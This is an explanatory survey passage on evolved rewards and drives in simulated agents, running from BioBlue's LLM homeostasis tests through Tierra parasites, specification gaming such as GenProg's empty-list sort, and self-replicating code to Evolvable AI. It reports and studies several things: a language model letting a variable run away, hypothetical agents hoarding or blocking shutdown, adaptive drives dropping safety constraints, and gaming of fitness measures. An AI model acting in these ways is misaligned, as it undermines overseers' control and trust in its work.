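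*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models only numbers. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a variable that also drifted at random. It earned one point for each unit added but lost ten points per unit of deviation whenever the variable was more than 10 away from its target. The models could see all their past actions and rewards. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini largely succeeded with one variable.

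With two independent variables, both models sometimes behaved well for many steps and then let one variable grow out of control. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first variable near its target of 100 while adding 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units to the second. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, and the second variable was almost 11,000 above its target. That last addition earned 325 points, while the penalty was roughly 110,000.

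The model was plainly not maximising its reward, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare its behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser. The steady increase better fits one of their hypotheses, that a language model may continue the pattern of its recent answers even when the pattern no longer serves the task. They leave the cause open and do not report how often the runs failed. Both models are small and, by late 2026, well behind the best available, so the experiment provides little evidence about current systems. Still, it shows that a model can understand a limited goal and fail to keep to it.

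Even an agent that keeps to its limits might be dangerous. The drive formula removes the reason to eat too much, but leaves a reason to guard against future hunger. An agent that plans far ahead could hoard food it will never eat, or stop people from switching it off if it expects the shutdown to disturb its variables. It could also build another agent, possibly one without limits, to protect its supplies. Pihlakas argues that such supporting goals should have diminishing returns, so that each further unit of security is worth less. That would weaken the incentive without removing it. Pihlakas's planned experiments include agents that can create either safe or runaway subagents, and agents whose superiors can change their objectives. The results so far show that limited goals are hard to learn, but not whether agents that learn them would be safer.

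### Controllers that last longer near food

A designer can also leave out the reward formula and let some controllers survive longer than others. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, did this as a first step towards a new design for AI agents. Today, hand-written software around a language model sets the model's objectives and determines when it retries or stops. Shkolnikov proposes moving some of these decisions into a separate adaptive component, the "artificial id", and leaving the language model to plan how to carry them out. The experiment tests only whether a component too simple to reason can acquire a useful drive.

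A controller steers a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish for a limited lifetime, measured by a clock that runs 20 times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, the program randomly picks one of the controllers still alive and puts a mutated copy in charge of the same body, which keeps its position and speed. A controller that stays near food survives longer, so it is more likely to be available for copying at any given moment. Controllers never receive a reward or score, and they cannot read their own clocks.

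Each controller had 20 adjustable parameters in the worlds where it could use its senses. Every run had 2,048 parallel lineages and lasted 100 controller lifetimes. Shkolnikov repeated each condition with three random seeds. The main measure was occupancy, the share of time the population spent in the zone near the food, averaged over the last 20 lifetimes.

In the first world, selection produced an exploit. A separate guidance command already pushed the body weakly towards an estimate of the food's position. Selection added a nearly constant backward push, which kept the body so slow that its heading stopped changing. Together, the two forces held it just inside the food zone. Shkolnikov had at first interpreted the improvement as learned steering, but a constant push that used no sensors worked equally well. A hand-built controller that used the sensors worked better still, so the evolved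 strategy was easy to find but not the best available.

In the second world, Shkolnikov made the guidance out of date so that a constant push was no longer enough. Occupancy rose from 0.034 in the starting population to 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 in the three runs, compared with 0.405 for the best constant push and 0.674 for a hand-built sensing controller. The controllers from the three runs performed much worse when Shkolnikov removed the signal for the food's direction, which shows that they were using it.

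In the third world, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food signal halfway through to test whether the population could abandon what it had learned. Populations that could no longer mutate steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. All three populations that kept mutating, and whose mutation size could itself evolve, recovered to above 0.405. Populations with a fixed mutation size recovered less reliably.

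In another test, the food moved to a second source that had previously been useless. Across three seeds, the adapting populations reached occupancies of 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715, compared with 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for the frozen ones. The adapting populations switched to the new source without anyone giving them a new objective. The experiment shows that this can happen, but three seeds are too few to establish how reliably.

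Shkolnikov uses "no reward" to mean that the program never calculates a score for steering or ranks the controllers. Survival still acts as a fitness criterion for the population, so there is still optimisation pressure. The itineraries in Bedau's genetic algorithm also had no access to their scores, but that algorithm did calculate them. Shkolnikov's program does slow the clock near food, and this rule, which Shkolnikov wrote, determines what the population will come to seek. Shkolnikov also supplied the body, the sensors, the guidance command and the process of mutation. Evolution can instead set the reward weights from which simulated animals then learn.

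The individual controllers do not learn during their lifetimes, and nothing suggests that they try to stay alive. The drive, if that is the right word, belongs jointly to the changing population of controllers and the body they steer. This matters for the proposed AI design, whose lasting drive would keep adapting from one task to the next, because tests done before release would not cover what the system later became.

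In the third world, the population dropped an old behaviour once that behaviour stopped helping it survive. This was harmless, but Shkolnikov warns that a larger system could drop a safety constraint in the same way. The experiment did not test this or connect a drive to a language model. Shkolnikov recommends keeping permissions, credentials and the record of actions outside the adaptive component, so that no change in the drive can give the system more authority.

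## Simulated animals whose rewards evolve

Shkolnikov's controllers evolved but never learned, whereas animals do both. Evolution favours whatever leaves descendants, but an animal learns to do what it finds rewarding. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman of the telephone laboratory Bellcore published a simulation that combined evolution and learning. Each creature inherited a standard of what is good and learned during its life to meet it.

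### Two inherited networks

The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls that hurt them and trees to hide in. A creature died when its energy or health ran out, and it could reproduce once it had stored enough energy. The program had no fitness formula. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the creatures' fitness as endogenous, because it emerged from everything that happened to a creature during its life.

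Each creature had two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the creature sensed into a single number, a rating of its situation. The weights of this network came from the creature's parents and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose each move. The creature inherited starting weights for this network too, but learning then changed them. The signal for learning was the change in the rating *E* from one step to the next:

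*r* = *E*(situation now) − *E*(situation one step ago)

The learning rule made the last move more likely in similar situations when *r* was positive, and less likely when *r* was negative. Suppose a creature rates its situation at 0.4 when a plant is three squares away and at 0.6 when the plant is next to it. Steps towards the plant raise the rating, so the creature learns to take them. If a mutation reversed the two ratings, the same rule would be just as effective at teaching the creature to walk away from food.

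Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one or neither. According to Mitchell and Forrest, the populations that could do both lasted longest on average before dying out. Those that could only learn lasted almost as long, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

The original paper reported no learning rates or statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt its simulated world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran each condition 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run.

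| Population | Mean survival in steps | Runs with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither (networks with fixed weights) | 905 | 3.3% |
| Neither (random walk) | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Learning accounted for most of the advantage, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The time limit probably explains much of this. A creature can learn something useful within its own life, but 2,000 steps leave little time for selection to sort good mutations from bad ones. The form of the controller also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules whose thresholds the creature could adjust, creatures that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural creatures that both learned and evolved.

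### Bad evaluations that selection does not remove

Ackley and Littman also let one well-adapted population run far beyond their usual time limit. It did well for a long time and then died out. Their findings about its genes matter more for alignment than the comparison of averages.

A gene that matters for survival tends to stay alike across a population because selection removes most of its mutations, while a gene that makes no difference varies more and more. Mitchell and Forrest report that, in the early generations, the genes for rating nearby food stayed alike while the genes for the starting action weights varied. The creatures had to learn to approach food and needed the right rating to do so. Later the pattern reversed. The creatures approached food from birth, and the genes for rating it had begun to vary.

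Biologists call the first part the Baldwin effect, in which a useful habit that each generation has to learn can become inborn, because learning keeps the creatures alive long enough for mutations to supply the habit directly. Ackley and Littman called the second part shielding, in which an action network that is good from birth protects a bad evaluation network from selection.

It could work as follows. A creature is born with a strong habit of approaching plants, but a mutation has reversed its rating of them. Each time it approaches a plant, its rating falls and learning weakens the habit a little. If the creature eats and reproduces before the habit wears off, its offspring inherit both the reversed rating and the full-strength habit, because learning doesn't change the genes. The mutation has barely affected reproduction, so it can spread by chance.

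A population in this state looks healthy but has lost its means of adapting. If later mutations weaken the inborn habit, or the surroundings change and the creatures must learn again, learning will lead them away from food. One long run cannot establish how often this happens.

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning kept poorly adapted agents alive in a world where evolution alone ended in extinction, but also hid how poorly adapted they were. Learning might even hide a partly wrong evaluation. A creature that rates both plants and walls as good could learn to find plants so quickly that it breeds despite injuring itself on walls.

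The same experiments included a reward that was wrong in a more ordinary way. Griffioen and his co-authors first rewarded their agents according to energy, which was a fair proxy for staying alive because agents without it starve. But a lineage also needs offspring, and the agents lost interest in mating. The problem went away when the researchers added a separate reward that always made mating pleasant.

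Shielding is a problem for anyone who judges a system's goals by its behaviour. A creature that habitually approaches food will pass a short test even if its evaluation is reversed. Only a longer period of learning, or a test that removes the habit, would reveal what it is learning to do. An AI system that starts out competent and keeps learning after release could have a similar fault.

Improving the genes by hand was also difficult. *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, describes how Ackley noticed that his most successful creatures were not using some of the resources in their world and edited their genes so that they would. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than those of the evolved creatures, and Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations.

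### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Someone might conclude that evolution should simply make animals want descendants, and that every other desire is an error that selection has not yet removed. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is wrong. They define the best reward function for a given learner as the one under which that learner achieves the highest expected fitness:

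*r*\* = the reward function *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the whole life of a learner that uses *r*, in an environment picked at random from those it might face, and *F* is the fitness of that life. During its life, the learner searches for behaviour that earns a lot of *r*, while an outer search looks for the *r* whose learners end up with high *F*.

Fitness itself is one candidate for *r*, so the best reward always does at least as well as using fitness as the reward. It can do much better when the learner has a short life, poor senses or an inaccurate model of the world.

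In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms on a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model's only input is what the bird senses at the moment, so it has no record of which corridors the bird has just checked.

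The researchers searched over rewards with two parts:

*r* = *β*₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *β*₂ · (1 − 1/*c*)

The number *c* is how many steps have passed since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so the second part rewards doing something it has not done lately. The average results over 200 environments were:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on variety | Worms eaten |
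|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life. It got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found food before. Under the best reward, a bird earned 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, for an action it had not taken in the same situation for ten steps, which was six times as much as it earned for a meal. It therefore searched the corridors repeatedly and ate far more than a bird rewarded only for eating.

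Another experiment put food in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 rewards that the team tried gave a hungry agent −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore played with the boxes while they were empty, and already knew the way to them when food appeared. Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents often did not stop to eat. Similarly, agents in the game with keys and chests went on collecting keys that they could no longer use.

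Singh and colleagues conclude that doing something for its own sake and doing it for an obvious benefit differ only in degree. Sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by wanting descendants directly, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it values some of the steps that lead to them.

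The best reward therefore depends on the learner. If the bird gained eyesight good enough to see every worm, its old reward would still favour variety over eating, making it a worse guide to fitness even though the bird is more capable. Singh and his co-authors found their rewards by using a computer to test many candidates against a fitness formula, so their work shows which rewards selection would favour. It doesn't show whether a population would arrive at such rewards just by living and dying, which researchers in Okinawa have tested.

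### Rewards for food and effort

Kenji Doya's group, now at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), began with robots. Its Cyber Rodents were small wheeled machines that looked for battery packs to recharge from and used infrared to exchange "genes", which held settings for their learning programs. With Stefan Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe, Doya evolved these settings along with shaping rewards, extra rewards that speed up learning. As Singh and colleagues point out, a shaping reward does not change which behaviour is best in the long run, and its influence fades as the agent learns. The designers therefore still decided what the robots were ultimately learning to do.

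Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let evolution set the whole reward. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a flat world and eat food by touching it. An agent's chance of dying rises with age and when its energy is low, and its chance of reproducing rises with its energy. A child inherits its parent's reward weights with small random changes, which are occasionally large. It does not inherit anything its parent learned. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from this reward:

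*r* = *w*_food · *n* + 0.01 · *w*_act · |*a*|

Here *n* is the number of food items the agent eats in a step, and |*a*| is its effort, the combined size of the two forces that move it. The inherited weights *w*_food and *w*_act start near zero and can evolve to any value between −10 and 10. Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive weight for food, like the pleasure of eating, and a negative one for effort, like fatigue.

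The simulation ran five times for about ten million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations. The food weight became positive in all five runs, and most agents ended with a value above 4. The action weight became slightly negative in three runs, as expected, but strongly positive in the other two, so those agents found effort rewarding in itself.

A positive action weight can make effort far more rewarding than food. Each of the two forces can reach 80, so full effort is √(80² + 80²), or about 113. If an agent's weights are both 5, a meal gives it a reward of 5, and one step of full effort gives it 0.01 × 5 × 113, or about 5.7. Agents in these runs averaged about one meal per 1,000 steps. Over that time, this agent would get a reward of 5 from food and about 5,700 from constant full effort.

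This uses up the agent's energy faster. An agent at rest uses 0.001 units of energy per step, so one meal lasts it 1,000 steps. At full effort it uses about 0.0033 units per step, and the same meal lasts about 300 steps. The reward formula has no term for lost energy, and no agent can learn from its own death. An agent with a slightly negative action weight, say −0.05, behaves quite differently. Full effort lowers its reward by about 0.057 per step, so 88 steps at full effort cancel out the reward from a meal, and the agent has reason to run only when food is likely to be near.

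Yet the strongly positive weights persisted. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that they help the young. A newborn has never eaten, so it cannot yet learn from a food reward, but a reward for effort gets it moving and makes it likely to find food. This is plausible because the average agent lived for about 6,300 steps and updated its policy every 1,024 steps, so it had only about six chances to learn. Singh and colleagues would expect the best reward for such a limited learner to differ from fitness. The same weight could harm an adult that already knows how to forage, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that rewards might need to change between childhood and adulthood.

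The finding depends on the researchers' choice of how much energy agents use when they exert themselves. They chose a low rate because populations died out at higher ones. When they raised it by half, five of ten test populations went extinct within about a million steps, and when they doubled it, all ten did. In another version of the world, the food moved to a different corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items. The action weight was then mostly negative in all five runs, even though agents lived about as long as before. Kanagawa and Doya take this to mean that skill matters more when food is harder to find by luck, and that selection then favours rewards that lead agents to save energy.

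### When fear evolved

Food is good for any animal, but the value of fear depends on what other animals do. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added a second species that eats the first. Prey and predators both learn, and both inherit four reward weights. For the prey, the reward is:

*r* = *w*_eat · *n* + 0.01 · *w*_act · effort + 0.1 · *w*_prey · *s*_prey + 0.1 · *w*_pred · *s*_pred

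Effort now runs from 0 to 1. The signals *s*_prey and *s*_pred measure how close the nearest other prey and the nearest predator are, from 0 for out of sight to 1 for touching. A prey animal with *w*_pred = −20 loses 2 points of reward for each step it spends touching a predator, and 1 point for each step when *s*_pred is 0.5. The researchers count a negative *w*_pred as fear and a positive *w*_prey as a social reward for being near other prey. They argue that fear of predators has to be inborn because an animal can't learn from being eaten.

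The main experiment had five runs, each with a different random seed. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps and produced about 500 generations of prey. Newborns again learned everything from scratch. Fear came to dominate among the prey in three runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight for predators, which made it rewarding to be near them.

In those two runs the prey also evolved a strong liking for one another. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have protected the prey in place of fear. The predators in these runs evolved hardly any attraction to prey, perhaps because they didn't need it when prey came to them.

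In one run, the prey split into two family lines after about five million steps. Members of one line mostly had a positive reward weight for predators and lived in larger groups. Members of the other were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came near. The lines coexisted for millions of steps, until the fearful line overtook the sociable one between steps eight and nine million. Both kinds of prey also appeared in the other runs, in different proportions, so a population need not settle on one reward even when all its members face the same dangers.

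Predators with larger mouths could catch prey from a wider range of angles, and prey facing them evolved stronger fear (more negative weights for predators) and more positive weights for company. A shortage of food made prey less sociable, presumably because neighbours compete for the same food. It barely changed their fear, since the number of predators fell as well.

The last experiment replaced the predators with pitfalls that never moved. An agent that touched one lost 10 units of energy, a serious loss given that reproduction takes 20 to 30. In all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya report, the agents evolved a positive weight for being near pitfalls instead of a fear of them, and many died there.

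The likely reason is that food collected around the pitfalls, which made being near a pitfall a proxy for being near food. Agents that approached pitfalls therefore found more to eat. A good forager could also survive the damage, and some agents lived after hitting a pitfall three or four times. Unlike predators, the pitfalls couldn't chase agents or multiply.

The reward formula adds to the problem because it contains a weight for closeness to a pitfall but none for the energy lost by falling in. The best policy near a pitfall is probably to come close without touching it, and a single weight on closeness cannot express that. Evolution could only select a positive or negative weight, and food made a positive one better overall. Designers who let evolution or training select a reward still decide which rewards are available.

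### Rewards that change during life

In all the simulations so far, a creature keeps the same reward from birth to death, so a population can correct a bad reward only over generations. Richard Bailey tried to speed up this correction in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. Other researchers have rewarded agents for surprise or for behaving in new ways. Bailey objects that such agents may not reliably find and exploit the specific things that help them survive.

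In Bailey's method, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), the entities in a simple simulated ecosystem revise their own reward functions as they learn. Without outside intervention, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that the initial rewards had encouraged, did more of what helped it, and responded appropriately to new items in its surroundings.

The ability that lets a population drop a harmful reward would have helped the agents that were drawn to pitfalls. But it could also let an AI system drop an initial reward that its developers wanted to keep, if that reward no longer served the standard used to revise its rewards.

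### How closely evolved rewards tracked fitness

Rewards for ordinary food matched fitness well. In the standard version of both Okinawan studies, eating became rewarding in every run. Rewards matched fitness much less closely for things that mattered less to survival.

The 2024 study also offered some agents a poor food, worth 0.2 units of energy instead of 1. Eating it still gained them energy, but the reward weight they evolved for it ranged from clearly negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of poor food might help agents hold out for better food. Another group of agents lived with a poisonous food that took energy away (the paper gives the loss as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another). In most runs these agents evolved a positive weight for the poison, though a smaller one than for ordinary food, and still survived.

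A mismatch like this can have two causes. The reward may be useful even though what it rewards is not, as with the bird's taste for variety. Or selection may have tolerated it, because mutation alone pushes the weights away from zero over time, and selection does not correct a weight that has little effect on survival. The liking for poison could have arisen this way, or it could help inexperienced agents learn to eat anything at all. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and with five runs per condition, some of the patterns may be due to chance.

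Selection constrained rewards even less when conditions were easy. When Kanagawa and Doya put the same food supply into a smaller world, agents lived for about 120,000 steps on average, roughly 19 times as long as before. Better rewards did not explain the longer lives, since the agents' food weights were only slightly positive and their action weights showed no clear tendency.

Predators with the largest mouths evolved, on average, a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya think this may have kept them from wiping out their prey. In one run that the researchers left out of the averages, predators with a strong appetite killed far more prey, the prey population collapsed, and the predators went extinct. But the one large-mouthed population that kept a positive reward for eating grew remarkably. The researchers generally left out runs in which a population died out, and for the richest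 food supply they used only five of thirteen runs. The published rewards are therefore those of surviving populations, and the rewards of the populations that failed may have matched fitness less closely.

In these simulations, selection corrected errors in a reward only to the extent that they reduced fitness in the environment where selection took place. Researchers disagree about how well evolution models AI training, but this limit does not depend on biology. Training can likewise leave a proxy in place if pursuing it loses too little reward, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues argued. In both cases, good performance is weak evidence about goals that have hardly been tested.

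Goals are also unusually easy to inspect in these simulations, because each agent's reward is a short list of numbers that the researchers can read. A large neural network has no such list. Even so, Kanagawa and Doya could not tell from the numbers alone what a positive weight for predators meant. They had to trace family lines, measure group sizes and record how sharply the prey turned when a predator came near.

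## Self-replicating programs in Tierra, Avida and random code

In the simulations of Ackley and Littman, and of Kanagawa and Doya, the simulator made the animals' offspring. Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray, at the University of Delaware, built a world in which the creatures are computer programs that copy themselves, so mutations can change how they reproduce. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that a simulator that does the copying must also contain the rules of selection, so its organisms cannot "invent their own fitness functions".

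### How Tierra works

Ray called the world Tierra, Spanish for Earth. It is a computer simulated in software, and in most of his runs its memory held 60,000 instructions. Each creature occupies a block of memory and has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running briefly. Random errors occasionally change an instruction or the result of executing one. When the memory fills up, the system deletes creatures, mostly the oldest. The system never scores creatures, and a type becomes common if it makes copies faster than the system deletes them.

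Ray wrote the first creature, the ancestor, by hand in 80 instructions. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length, requests a free block of memory of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own processor.

Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it. Ray therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which a program finds a piece of code by its pattern rather than by numerical address. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 sends the processor to the nearest occurrence of the opposite pattern, 1110. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which interact when their surfaces fit together. The search can extend into other programs, so programs can execute one another's code, although they can write only in memory that the system has given them.

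### Parasites, resistant hosts and cheats

The ancestor's copying routine starts with one of these markers. Mutation produced a creature of 45 instructions that had lost the routine but still searched for it. This creature cannot reproduce alone, but near a complete creature its search leads to the neighbour's routine, which its processor then runs to copy its own instructions. A file list distributed with Tierra and archived by DiscMaster labels this creature the archetypal parasite.

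The parasite spreads because it is only 45 instructions long, while the ancestor is 80. If all creatures get the same processor time and every instruction takes equally long to copy, then in the time it takes to copy 720 instructions, an ancestor can make 9 copies of itself and a parasite can make 16. Each parasite also needs little more than half as much free memory. It does no direct damage to its host, since it only executes the host's code, but its offspring fill memory that the host's offspring could have used.

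This advantage lasts only while hosts are nearby. As parasites crowd out the hosts, more of the parasites' searches fail and their numbers drop. Any host that parasites cannot use has an advantage over other hosts. A mutation could conceivably protect a host by changing the marker on its copying routine, as long as the host's own search changes to match. Resistant hosts did evolve in Tierra, and so did creatures that exploited the parasites.

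Ray called these hyper-parasites. When a parasite's processor enters a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps the processor and replaces its record of what to copy with the hyper-parasite's own location and length. The parasite's processor then makes hyper-parasites. Once hyper-parasites had become common, some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, by passing control of their processors between neighbours. Cheats then exploited the groups by receiving control and not giving it back, as the University of Delaware Messenger described in 1992.

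The whole sequence began with one creature that could only copy itself. No one programmed a reward for exploitation, and none of these creatures is complex enough to represent a victim or a plan. Ray did, however, supply a working replicator, limit the memory and let creatures execute their neighbours' code. This kind of parasite could not exist without access to that code. The advantage of copying with less computation also favoured creatures that did not exploit others. The smallest independent replicator in the file list has 22 instructions, little more than a quarter of the ancestor's length.

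Like the evolving programs in VENUS, Tierra's creatures could not get into the real computer's operating system. Ray wanted this partly for safety, because programs that evolved in the code of real machines might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

Ray later continued this work at the ATR research laboratories in Kyoto Prefecture, Japan. There, Ray (1994) described his approach in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* as inoculating the digital computer with evolution by natural selection. *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998) credits two colleagues at ATR, one of whom, Tsukasa Kimezawa, wrote communication code for a version that ran across a network. Ray had called Tierra's evolution open-ended, but the supply of new kinds of creature in such worlds eventually levels off.

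### Avida and rewards for logic

In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 magazine feature, the physicist Christoph Adami called Tierra a proof of concept. He wanted a system for controlled experiments, like the bacteria Richard Lenski was studying, and in the 1990s he developed Avida with students at Caltech. Avida's organisms also copy themselves, but the experimenter can give them extra processing time for performing chosen tasks.

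*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complex ability can evolve. The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could only replicate. Programs received strings of 32 ones and zeros and earned energy by outputting the correct result of any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only built-in logic operation was NAND, which outputs a 0 only where both strings have a 1. EQU takes at least five NAND operations.

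Performing a function that needs at least *n* NAND operations multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2ⁿ, so EQU multiplied it by 32 and the simplest functions by 2. Each function counted only once, and the factors multiplied together. An organism that performed all nine functions therefore got about 34 million (2²⁵) times as much energy as one that performed none.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population the researchers examined most closely, it appeared at the 111th step in the winning line of descent, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. The organism that first performed EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. The previous step had been a harmful mutation that cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed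 it.

The rewards for simpler functions mattered collectively. In 36 other environments, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of these functions, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. Lenski and his co-authors got the ability they wanted by rewarding steps towards it, whereas Ray had not sought parasites and had no reward to withdraw when they appeared. Parasites can also be useful to an experimenter. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a later Avida study in which organisms that evolved alongside parasites became more complex than those that evolved without them.

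### Getting what the measure rewards

Avida checked all 32 digits of an answer, so a wrong answer was unlikely to earn the reward. Other researchers used looser measures and got results they did not want. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of such surprises and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Because they asked for surprising stories, the collection does not show how often these failures happen. But they think a badly chosen fitness measure is probably the most common source of surprise in their field.

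In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but they became tall and rigid and fell over. When a rigid creature topples, its centre moves sideways by about half its height, so a taller creature scores higher without taking a step. Some creatures added a somersault and got further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature fall and settle before the measurement began.

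GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, makes random changes to a program and keeps the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers used it to repair a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The winning version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. The test writers had not thought to exclude this because a human programmer would be unlikely to submit it.

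In the third case, simulated agents were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible in every generation so that agents could not inherit the answer. Some networks scored highly even though they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so an agent could succeed by eating every second object. Randomizing the order removed this shortcut.

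The falling towers and the empty list are clear cases of specification gaming. The alternating food is closer to CoinRun, because the reward was right but the objects came in an order that let a simpler habit earn as much reward as the intended skill.

In all three cases a person noticed the problem, usually by watching the winners, and fixed it. Such problems are easy to see when the winner is a tower lying on its side, but harder to see when the product is too complicated for anyone to inspect.

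### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski both started with a hand-written replicator, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. The language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move a reading and a writing position, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one position to the other, and repeat a section. The other 246 possible values of a byte do nothing, so a random program contains only two or three instructions on average.

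In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random. It joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it, cuts it in half again and returns both halves to the soup. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners while they run. There is no fitness function, and the computer never adds or removes a program. If a program *S* happens to copy itself over its partner *F*, the result is:

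*S* + *F* → 2*S*

Both copies can then do the same to new partners. A replicator therefore spreads and replaces programs that do not copy themselves, although nothing in the system rewards copying.

To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how much of the soup's structure comes from the order of its bytes:

high-order entropy = (bits per byte, judging only by how common each byte is) − (bits per byte after compression)

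For random bytes this is about 8 − 8 = 0, because they cannot be compressed. For a soup made of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, the first term is 6 and the second is close to 0, so the score is nearly 6. The researchers used a score of 1 as the mark of a takeover. They ran each of these conditions 1,000 times:

| Condition | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with mutation | about 16,000 | about 40% |
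| Random start, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | about 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random start, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs show that replicators were rarely present at the start. Any that were would have had time to take over, as about a fifth of the planted ones did. Replicators also arose in the runs without mutation, so random changes from outside are unnecessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

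Members of the same Google team have since corrected part of this conclusion. In 2024 they could only detect a replicator after it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, test each program directly by running it repeatedly with random partners and checking whether most of its bytes reappear in the same places. They compared the interacting soup with programs made of independent random bytes:

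| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Interaction outperformed plain random sampling by a factor of about six, but a better mix of bytes easily outperformed interaction. The best mixes depend on the researchers' prior knowledge of replicators, but even so, the soup is not an especially good way to discover replicators. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs in Lisp through random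 search.

Replicators still need to interact with other programs to spread, because they copy themselves over those programs. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that joined pieces with a long history of copying, replicators still appeared but did not take over the soup.

How often replicators arise also depends on the language. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself in billions of executions. None arose in a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator either. But when the researchers put a handwritten replicator into either soup, its copies often took over quickly. Replicators can thus spread easily in a language where they are very unlikely to arise by themselves.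 This matters for AI because a person could write the first replicator, as Ray did.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, draws on this line of work to warn about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems would make copies, pass on variations and differ in how well they spread. The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls.

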